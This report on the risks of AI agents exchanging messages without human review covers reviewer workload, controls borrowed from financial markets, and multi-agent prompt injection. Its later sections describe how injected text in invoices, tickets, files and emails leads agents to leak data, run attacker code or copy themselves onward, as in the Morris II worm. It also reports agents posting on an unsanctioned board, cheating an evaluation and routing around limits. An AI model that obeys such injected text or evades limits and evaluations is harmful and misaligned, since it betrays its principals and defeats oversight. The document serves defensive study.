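# Risks and safeguards in machine-to-machine AI communication without human review

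## What changes when no person reads the messages

Machine-to-machine AI communication is the exchange of messages between AI systems, where the output of one system becomes the input of the next. A person may set the task and see the result, but programs write the messages in between and other programs act on them. The practice is fairly new. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the developer of the Claude models, AI models were broadly available only as chatbots that answered questions a couple of years ago. A person could ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a program that receives one can make a payment or disclose information before anyone sees the answer.

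### Terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling tools or messaging other programs, to carry out a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces output such as text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. In a tool call, for example, the model outputs the name and details of an operation, such as searching a database or sending a message, and the harness executes it. Everything the model uses at a given step, from its instructions to the latest tool result, must fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

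The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. A schema is a fixed description of the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. Prompt injection is hidden or visible text that a model treats as an instruction while processing material, against its principal's wishes. It works because instructions and data arrive in the same context window. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions separate from content.

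A human-facing system is an AI system whose output a person reads before it has an effect. A machine-facing system gets most of its inputs from other machines and sends most of its outputs to them. One agent can be both. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who hands a single task to an agent, which then deals with the agents of hotel and train companies. The traveller reads the itinerary but not the messages between the agents. Standards such as MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, are designed to carry this kind of traffic.

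### An insurance claim, with and without a clerk

Suppose a man breaks his wrist abroad and asks his AI agent to claim on his travel insurance. The agent sends the insurer's agent his policy number, the hospital's invoice and the discharge letter. The insurer's agent checks the claim against the policy and instructs a payment agent, which transfers the money. In the file, the incident date appears as 03/04, which could mean 3 April or 4 March, and his cover began on 15 March. The discharge letter lists an antidepressant unrelated to his wrist. The small print on the invoice includes an instruction to send the money to a different bank account.

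In one version of the story, a clerk at the insurer reads each message before it goes on. She phones the claimant to check the date and is told it is 3 April. The small print looks wrong to her, so she also phones the hospital and learns that nobody there wrote it. She sends the payments desk a name, a verified account number and an amount, and keeps the medical letter in the claims file. Then she signs the decision. This takes two days, while other claims wait.

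Without the clerk, the exchange takes seconds. The whole file, including the small print, enters the context window of the insurer's agent. Nothing requires the agent to ask about the date. It may correctly guess 3 April, or it may guess 4 March and reject a valid claim. It may ignore the line about the bank account or treat it as an instruction. It then writes to the payment agent and attaches the discharge letter, unless its designers have prevented this.

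Most claims have a clear date and invoice, and for those the machines would probably reach the same answer as the clerk, two days sooner. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in Australia the insurer's AI agents cut the handling time for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars from around seven days to less than one.

### What the clerk contributed

The clerk's slowness was itself a safeguard. If she handled forty files a day, a bad rule could spoil at most forty by evening, however poor her judgement. The delay also left time for somebody to step in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists what a timely intervention depends on: the delay between an AI system's output and its effect, how well operators can observe the system's state, how often and how closely they pay attention, and whether they can correct a fault once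 they find it. Without the clerk, the delay shrinks to seconds and nobody is watching. Correction gets harder too. Reid and colleagues point out that once money or data has crossed into another organisation, the sender cannot take it back alone.

The clerk also interpreted what she read. Reid and colleagues give an example of what can happen when nobody does. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text that omits the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a schema instead, the empty fields are visible, and the booking agent stops to ask. A schema would help less with an ambiguous date such as 03/04, because that field is full and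 looks valid. A stricter date format would fix that, but a designer has to foresee each ambiguity, while the clerk could handle ones that nobody foresaw.

The discharge letter stayed in the claims file because she understood who needed it. Developers train most language models to converse with a single user, and Reid and colleagues observe that such models do not reliably track which information belongs to whom. In the tightly scoped business systems they looked at, an agent that hands over a task passes on the full original context. This leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents, but in the insurance case it would also send information about the antidepressant to the payment system.

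Her signature meant that the claimant, a manager or a court had someone to question. An agent cannot lose its job or pay damages, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions. Naming that party does not identify which agent went wrong. The reasons for a decision may be scattered across several agents' contexts and, in the insurance case, across more than one organisation.

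Human reviewers make mistakes, and the value of restoring human review depends on how many. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of business agents that refer some cases to people, calculates this effect. When the assumed success rate of human review falls from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that need review rises by 23 percentage points, and no policy that still leaves some cases to the agent achieves a reliability above 77.5%. These success rates were not measured on real reviewers, but a system that refers every case to people is exactly as reliable as those people, whatever their actual success rate.

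### Which risks grow and which shrink

Some dangers get worse when machines write only to machines. Many copies of an agent can run from one specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then appears in all of them, whereas a group of clerks would make different mistakes. Hostile text is also more likely to succeed. Small print that redirects a payment looks suspicious to a clerk, but a model may take it for an instruction and pass it to other agents. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that even agents that each stay true to their goals can produce bad outcomes when they interact. They cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the US stock market that cost roughly a trillion dollars. Those algorithms were far simpler than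 today's agents, so the crash supports the point about interaction but is little evidence of how often language models would repeat it.

Other risks are smaller when no person reads the messages. A chatbot can flatter or frighten a vulnerable user, and Allianz lists manipulative AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities among the uses it rules out. When a payment agent receives the message, there is no person to manipulate or to trust the message too much because it is fluent. The decision still affects the claimant, however, so Allianz keeps a human contact available to customers whose claims its systems process automatically.

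Machine senders are also easier to constrain. People describe accidents in their own words, so a system that serves them has to accept free text. A claims agent can instead send fixed fields, such as the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents in an example from Reid and colleagues, and ordinary software can check every message against that schema. Designers do not always use this advantage. In the coding and question-answering systems that *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) covers, reasoning and answers were the most common content of agents' messages, at over 90% of responses. Exchanges with hardly any structure can lose their substance. On Moltbook, a platform where agents post and comment, *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post above them. Moltbook is very different from a claims department,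 but a claims department would use the same remedy the study suggests, which is explicit coordination through structured protocols.

In the broken wrist case, the effect of removing the human reader depends on the part of the file. Machines can exchange an amount and a verified account number with little lost. The discharge letter is private, is written in free text and can contain stray instructions, all of which made a human reader useful.

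### Degrees of human review

Human review means that a person reads a message or proposed action before it takes effect and can stop it. A company can give that up for most messages and still keep people involved, in ways that differ in what they catch. At an insurer with no review at all, nobody reads anything before or after a claim is paid. If someone reads one claim in fifty before payment, that person can stop a bad claim in the sample but none of the other forty-nine. Review after payment can cover every claim and expose a pattern, but the money has already gone out. If a person must approve final actions such as payments, that person sees each proposal, perhaps with a summary, but doesn't read the messages that led to it.

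Allianz launched Project Nemo, a system of seven agents, in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils during storms and power cuts. According to Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims*, the agents check coverage, verify the weather, screen for fraud and calculate the payout, and a human adjuster makes the final payment decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* also says that experienced staff confirm every outcome. The company's broader account of its AI use instead emphasizes that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers and that dashboards compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. These descriptions are compatible, but the safeguards would protect different people. Sending only rejections to a person protects the claimant from a wrong refusal but leaves the insurer exposed to a wrong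 payment.

Allianz has gone further in German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and sends cases to human experts when the system is uncertain. This is close to the version of the wrist claim without a clerk, with two differences. The software extracts set fields from an invoice and checks them against the policy, a narrower job than reading a discharge letter. The process also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, so an agent that had settled on 4 March without detecting any would not refer the claim to a person.

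Expert review can reveal an AI agent's errors after the fact. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an agent in a customer support chat where neither side has to reply at once. Experts continued to check its work after launch. Over 19 days of available results, they found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12.07%), which were identified only afterwards. In an earlier trial of 747 interactions, the error rate was 9.3% for the agent and 25.9% for the control, though the mix of customers may have differed between the two periods. Customers who read the agent's answers could object to them, but a payment agent receiving the same answers would simply have acted on them.

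### Where machines already write to machines

The largest measurement comes from one supplier, Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce for no more than a few percent each. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures suggest that fully unattended exchanges with lasting effects are still a small part of the total. They are limited evidence, however, because Claude itself made the classifications, Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model, and involvement "in some way" is a much looser standard than reading each message. Human involvement was also lower on highly complex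 tasks, at 67% of calls, than on the simplest, at 87%.

From interviews with companies, Reid and colleagues likewise found in mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The exception was software development, where an orchestrator commonly starts worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

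People may still review what these agents produce, and such review has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for changes written by people. The quality of the reviews is less certain. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only human reviewer was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the comparison between agents and people reverses depending on whether this developer is counted as an independent reviewer.

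In customer service and purchasing, a person is usually still at one end of the exchange. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within limits the retailer sets, but people negotiate for the suppliers, according to Reid and colleagues. Pricing is more automated, and retailers' systems change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Customer service can become machine-to-machine without any decision by the company, because consumers have begun to send their own agents to services built for people. A system its owner regards as human-facing may already be exchanging messages with a machine.

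Security operations are harder to document. The nearest examples in Reid and colleagues are systems that respond to technical incidents. Microsoft's Azure SRE agent works across an organisation's infrastructure. In a trial by the Australian telecoms company Telstra, agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network functions to healthy hardware. Such systems are meant to act quickly, and they could not do so if a person had to read every message first.

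## Messages that arrive faster than people can review them

A clerk's slow pace limits how much damage can be done, but AI agents that answer each other in seconds have no such limit. Reviewers fall behind, losses build up before anyone reacts, and an attacker whose first message fails can send another thousand with almost no effort.

### How many reviewers a stream of messages needs

To read every message as it arrives, an organisation needs enough reviewers to match the workload:

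reviewers on duty = messages per hour × hours it takes to read one message

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI agents exchanged on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. The agents sent them over about five days, an average of about 583 an hour. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, reading one hour's worth would take 4.9 hours, so about five people would have to be reading around the clock. In eight-hour shifts, that would require about fifteen people a day, before allowing for breaks and days off.

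This estimate assumes that messages arrive evenly, but traffic on the board peaked on 11 July. If traffic ran at three times the average for one hour, five reviewers could read 600 messages in that hour and 1,150 would pile up. Once traffic returned to the average, the reviewers could clear only 17 messages an hour from the backlog, so they would need almost three days to finish it.

Thirty seconds per message is also optimistic. The count includes more than 5,000 files, most of them compressed archives that a reviewer would have to unpack. Wijk and colleagues also found the messages difficult to interpret without a lot of context. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about twenty people on duty instead of five.

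A large company could afford to keep twenty people on duty, so people could in principle have read everything on the board. Delay is a harder problem. At 30 seconds a message, human review adds ten minutes to a chain of twenty messages, each a reply to the one before. If every message also waits an hour for a free reviewer, the chain takes most of a day. Companies use agents partly for their speed, so this delay gives them a strong reason to drop the review. Review after delivery would come too late to stop anything. Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

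The agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions, are far longer than their messages, but a reviewer has to read them to learn why an agent sent a message or what the recipient did next. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours. Keeping pace with the agents over five days would take about 540 people on duty around the clock. The three investigators handed much of this analysis to AI agents, whose work they describe as often unreliable.

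### Losses that build up before anyone reacts

Automated systems were exchanging consequential messages in financial markets long before language models existed, and regulators have documented failures of those systems. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the SEC, explains how the mistake happened.

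Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. Before a new trading programme opened, a technician installed updated software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when new orders arrived with this setting, the eighth server ran the old code. That code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting what remained. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

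From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. Staff did not usually review emails of this type, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up on their risk monitor, but the monitor did not display the relevant limits, send automatic alerts or stop orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working, which made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

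The account where the position was building had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that would block orders. The firm ended up with net long positions of $3.5 billion in some stocks and net short positions of $3.15 billion in others. At the average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. A person watching the screen could not have reacted in that time, though an automatic check could have. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

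The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, covers two liquidity crises, or shortages of willing traders. One was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and the other was in individual stocks. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, a mutual fund used an algorithm to sell roughly 35,000 E-Mini contracts in less than 14 minutes. In an earlier selling programme that involved manual trading, the first 75,000 took five hours. The algorithm was therefore selling about ten times as fast.

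SEC chair Schapiro (2010) testified to the US Senate that the Dow Jones index had fallen about 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. and then lost another 573 points, or 5.5%, in five minutes. Some movements in the futures market were much faster. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, recorded a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. That fall triggered an automatic five-second pause at around 2:45 p.m. New York time, and the price rallied by more than 40 points after trading resumed. The Dow's five-minute fall lasted until about 2:47, so pausing the futures market did not immediately stop the fall in stocks. The trillion dollars that SIPRI gives as the cost of the crash is best understood as a fall in share values at the worst moment, not as a realised loss like Knight's.

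### Agents that favour the fastest reply

Agents can also make speed a commercial advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one. The businesses were fictional contractors and Mexican restaurants. A customer might want the lowest price for a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's gain was the order's value minus the price paid.

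The experiments covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with five runs of each experiment. Agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first, but the smallest advantage they found was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 agents in the contractor market chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first offer.

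These rates do not measure how much money customers lost. If all the offers are equally good, taking the first one loses them no money and saves time. In a more worrying experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed agents 100 search results instead of three, and customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that with more results, agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to wait.

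If the preference persists outside the simulation, it will penalise businesses that use human review. A contractor whose manager spends ten minutes checking each quote would lose to a competitor whose agent replies at once, even if the manager's quote were better. The marketplace could reduce this pressure by collecting offers for a fixed period and releasing them together. Some indirect evidence suggests this would help. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did not. In the contractor market, it picked the third-listed business 66.7% of the time, so a marketplace would also have to shuffle the offers.

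### Cheap retries

An attacker benefits from speed in a different way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. Suppose the small print on a doctored invoice redirects a payment once in a thousand tries, so that p is 0.1%. With 1,000 invoices, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. An agent that sends one invoice a second can send the first thousand in under 17 minutes. The clerk, reading forty files a day, would need 25 working days to read them and would probably become suspicious in the first week.

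Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher. SIPRI notes that an agent based on a language model may respond differently each time it receives the same input. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed by repeating a failed message. Success also depends heavily on the target. When Bansal and colleagues placed manipulative text in business descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while injected instructions often diverted all payments from agents that used GPT-4o or either of two smaller models.

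In an extreme case, a message might always work on one system in a thousand and never on the other 999. Its average success rate is 0.1%, as before. An attacker who sends it a thousand times to one randomly chosen system still has only a 0.1% chance of success, but is certain to succeed by sending it once to each of the thousand systems. In this case, repeating the message to a single target is less dangerous than the formula implies, and distributing it widely is more dangerous.

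Both sides can also learn between attempts. An attacker who rewrites the message after each failure raises p. Several attackers can improve faster by pooling their results, as the agents on the OpenAI board did when they tried to cheat their evaluation. A defender can lower p by changing the system after the first suspicious message, or stop the attempts by blocking the sender.

### Limits and halts in financial markets

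After the flash crash, regulators adopted controls that do not depend on a person reacting in time. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. According to the SEC's order against Knight, the first firm penalized for breaking the rule, a broker's controls must prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also prevent orders that have an erroneous price or size or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

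Trading halts apply to the whole market rather than to a single broker. Under a pilot scheme that The Trade described in 2010, every US trading venue had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The scheme covered the stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and some exchange-traded funds. The halt gives traders time to check whether a price reflects real news or a malfunction, and prevents them from trading the stock on another US venue in the meantime.

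### Applying the same controls to agents

Companies that run AI agents can borrow several of these ideas. A rate limit caps how many messages or actions an agent can send in a given period, and a spending limit caps how much money it can commit. A delay holds an action for a fixed time so that someone can cancel it. A circuit breaker halts automated activity when a measured quantity, such as the number of payments per minute, passes a set limit.

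Suppose the insurer's payment agent can make 100 payments an hour, averaging $500, and staff take three hours to notice a fault and stop it. The fault could cost $150,000. A spending limit of $20,000 a day would cap that day's loss at $20,000, however slowly the staff reacted. A deliberate delay could apply to only some payments. In the broken wrist case, a one-day hold on payments to any new bank account would give the insurer time to phone the hospital, without slowing payments to known accounts.

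How well a limit works depends on what it counts. If the insurer blocks each sender after ten suspicious invoices, the attacker in the earlier example has about a 1% chance of success instead of 63%. But an attacker with a hundred accounts can still make a thousand attempts, so the insurer also needs a limit on the total from all senders. Knight similarly set limits for some of its trading groups but had no automatically enforced limit for the whole firm, and the group limits ignored exposure from outstanding orders. A spending limit for AI agents would repeat that second mistake if it counted completed payments but not those approved and still pending.

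A circuit breaker also has to stop the activity without waiting for a person. SIPRI describes monitoring systems at AI laboratories with circuit breakers that call for human intervention when activity crosses a threshold. If the agents keep running until somebody responds, the company is in much the same position as Knight's staff, who had a monitor that showed the problem but could not stop it. Stopping the agents first would also give engineers time to diagnose a fault without the risk that a mistaken repair immediately multiplies the damage.

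### Where the comparison with trading fails

Orders to buy and sell shares consist mostly of numbers, so limits on price, quantity or total exposure can catch much of what goes wrong with them. Agents' messages often contain free text, and a harmful message can stay within every rate and spending limit. For example, an insurer's agent that forwards a discharge letter to the wrong company has sent one message and spent nothing. Numerical limits are therefore much better at containing a rapid series of payments than at preventing a single disclosure.

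Pauses also work differently for AI agents than for markets. CME Group's five-second pause was meant to give other traders time to place orders, and more than 250 firms were active in the market around that time. An AI agent that resumes after five seconds still has the same messages in its context window. If one of them contains a malicious instruction, the agent may carry on where it stopped. The pause helps only if a person or another program uses the time to remove the message, cancel the action or revoke the agent's access.

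Stock exchanges also have a regulator that can order a halt at every venue. The insurer can stop its own agents but not the claimant's or the hospital's, and no equivalent authority can halt all three at once. Even inside one organisation, closing a single channel may not be enough. The agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated mostly used the message board, but they also passed files through outside services. A faulty order router like Knight's repeats its error until someone stops it, but an agent that meets a limit may look for another way to finish its task. Spending limits are harder to evade if the payment system enforces them, because the agent can then pay only through the system that counts the money.

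### What a wrong halt costs

A halt can cause harm too. CME Group argued after the flash crash that if its futures market had been unavailable, the stock market might not have been able to absorb the extra trading, with far greater consequences. CME Group earns its money from trading, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the same concern applies to agents that keep a service running. If a circuit breaker wrongly stopped Telstra's network agents during an outage, critical functions could remain on failing hardware until engineers moved them.

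False alarms accumulate in the same way as an attacker's retries. Suppose a circuit breaker checks activity once a minute and wrongly detects a fault in 0.1% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false halt across a day's 1,440 checks is 76%. Staff who have to restart the system after false halts most days may begin to restart it without checking for a fault, or raise the threshold until the breaker no longer reacts to real faults.

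The acceptable number of false halts depends on how much a halt costs and how much stopping a real fault saves. If a halt costs the insurer $10,000 in delayed work and stopping a real fault saves $200,000, halting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real fault is above 5%. The insurer should therefore accept up to 19 false halts for each real fault it stops. If a halt costs $100,000, the probability has to exceed 50%. These calculations leave out an attacker who learns what triggers the breaker and sets it off on purpose to shut the service down.

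A narrower halt does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. The insurer could stop payments to new accounts while letting its agents continue to check policies and request documents. It would also need a record of payments already made, because an agent that restarts halfway through a task might otherwise pay the same claim twice.

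## Malicious instructions that pass from one agent to another

Spending limits and circuit breakers respond to how much agents do, but the instructions in the small print of the doctored hospital invoice only have to work once. Whoever wrote them has no access to the insurer's systems and cannot message the payment agent, so the fraud depends on the insurer's own claims agent reading the instructions and passing them on.

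### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

The model predicts its response from all the text in its context window, which includes both its instructions and material such as an invoice. Because developers have trained it to follow instructions, a sentence phrased as an instruction makes it more likely to comply, even if that sentence is in the invoice.

The harness usually adds markers to show where the task ends and the invoice begins. Training can teach a model to give less weight to text behind certain markers, but this is only a learned tendency, and the model may ignore the instruction in one invoice and follow a slightly different one in the next. An ordinary payments program can store a customer's comment in a field that it never executes, but a language model has no equivalent field.

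Messages from other agents are harder to handle, because many of them are supposed to contain instructions. A claims agent could in principle ignore every instruction in an invoice, but a payment agent cannot ignore the claims agent's requests, because its job is to carry them out. Han (2026) notes in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that an agent using the A2A standard treats a task from a remote agent as legitimate. Han also describes attacks that exploit the harness, which can relabel text from a tool as the user's or developer's when it reassembles the context. The model then gives that text more weight.

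### How an instruction reaches an agent the attacker cannot contact

Suppose the claims agent follows the instructions in the invoice's small print and writes a new message asking the payment agent to send the money to the account named there. The payment agent sees only this message, not the invoice. The message gives a name, an amount and an account number, and it comes from the agent that sends the payment agent all its work. It contains none of the suspicious wording and no sign that the account number came from an outsider. Authenticating the sender would not help, because the claims agent really did send the message.

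This is a single relay, in which harmful content moves one step and stops. The damage depends on the receiving agent's permissions. Since 1988, computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The attacker cannot move the insurer's money, but the payment agent can, and the false request makes that agent a confused deputy. An agent that reads the hostile text itself and has the necessary permissions can also become a confused deputy without a relay.

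A self-copying instruction also includes a command to reproduce the attack text in the agent's own output, so the next agent receives the full instruction and can pass it on. The invoice fraud doesn't need copying, since one payment completes it. Copying helps an attacker who wants to reach an agent several steps away or affect as many agents as possible.

### Misusing a colleague's permissions

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the two GPT models. In each test, a user asked the system to look at a file or webpage that an attacker had prepared.

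In the simplest version, the file contained a false error message saying that the system had to run the file to read it. The file-reading agent reported this error to the orchestrator, which treated it as genuine and told another agent, which could execute code, to run the file. This gave the attacker control of the machine. Triedman and colleagues attribute the weakness to the status reports that agents use to coordinate. An orchestrator needs these reports to recover from real errors, so it cannot simply ignore them.

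In the main test, a webpage led the system to download and open such a file. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded roughly 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and orchestrator, though the rates listed for individual models imply averages of up to 77%. Older injection methods aimed at a single agent succeeded at most 1% of the time.

The models' own refusals gave little protection. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user asked for it directly, but in the webpage test, systems using GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of attempts. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent wrote the code instead, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

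*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would install malware when the same request came from different sources. When the request was in the user's prompt, 17 models complied. When it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 did. All 18 complied when one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had access to a terminal, to run the command, including a Llama 4 model that had resisted both of the other attacks.

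The result for all 18 models is weaker than it sounds because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if the malware ran even once in up to 18 attempts (six prompts, with up to three runs each). If the attempts were independent, a model that complied only 10% of the time would have an 85% chance of counting as vulnerable. The agents also had minimal security instructions, and the second agent's only role was to execute what the first one sent. The experiment is good evidence that a model's refusals to users do not carry over to requests from other agents, but much weaker evidence of how often a carefully designed system would fail.

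A similar problem appeared in ServiceNow's commercial platform, which companies use to handle support requests, among other things. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells risk detection for such platforms. Costello added a line to a support ticket telling any AI agent that read it to abandon its task and email him sensitive data from another person's ticket. An agent with a simple job, such as sorting tickets, then called on other agents that could read customer records and send email. The agents acted with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator, so a ticket's author could exploit those permissions without having them, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

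ServiceNow replied that the system was operating "as designed", which is accurate in the narrow sense that each agent did something it had permission to do. The company updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents and credited AppOmni with the finding, but the feature was still on by default when AdExchanger reported the case. By contrast, ServiceNow quickly fixed a separate, more conventional flaw that let an attacker use an email address to impersonate an account holder.

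Costello wanted the feature to be off by default and argued that only human approval could fix the problem. That default would at least prevent customers from taking on the risk unknowingly. But his claim about human approval is probably too strong. If the agent that sorts tickets had been unable to reach customer records, directly or through another agent, the line in the ticket could not have caused this leak, even with no person watching.

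### Instructions that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built chains of agents that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or webpage containing the attack text, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the output. Lee and Tiwari paired 120 user requests with three types of attack (scams, malware links and manipulated content), for 360 combinations. They also tested data theft, which required one agent to retrieve personal records and another to write code that sent them to the attacker. Triedman and colleagues summarise the attack's success rate with GPT-4o as over 80%.

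Self-copying helped attacks most when agents could see little of each other's conversation. When every agent saw the full message history, the attack text reached all of them anyway. There, copying raised the success rate on GPT-4o by about 14% for the three simpler attacks, but it made data theft less successful in longer chains, perhaps because the agents had an extra task. When each agent saw only part of the history, attacks without copying rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying attacks still worked, with a success rate about 20% lower than when agents shared everything. Limiting what agents see therefore gives some protection but does not stop self-copying attacks.

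GPT-3.5 resisted infection better than the more capable GPT-4o, partly because it made mistakes. GPT-4o ignored the malicious text in 66% of the self-copying attacks that failed against it, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Many of the other failures with GPT-3.5 happened because it copied the text badly or did not carry out the task. When an attack succeeded, GPT-4o followed the instructions more precisely.

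In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) present Morris II, a worm named after the internet worm of 1988. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris II targets email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting an email. If the assistant retrieves the attacker's email, it reads instructions to add private information and a copy of the attack to the new draft. Once the user sends that draft, the recipient's assistant stores the attack too.

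Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The attack still works only if the assistant automatically stores, retrieves and processes the message.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 emails from each of 20 employees' mailboxes in the public archive of emails from Enron, a US energy company. Their main model was Gemini 1.5 Flash. An earlier version used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, according to CPO Magazine. The assistant wrote 3,000 drafts, split equally among replies, expansions of text the user had begun, and new emails based on a subject line. With 20 emails in the context, around 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both private information and an exact copy of the attack. The rate was lower for emails based only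 on a subject line because the assistant retrieved the malicious message less often.

In simulated chains of 20 users, the attack text, once retrieved, worked more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step. Its success rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th step, depending on how many emails were in the context. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reproduced the text almost every time at the 20th step, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had fallen to 64%.

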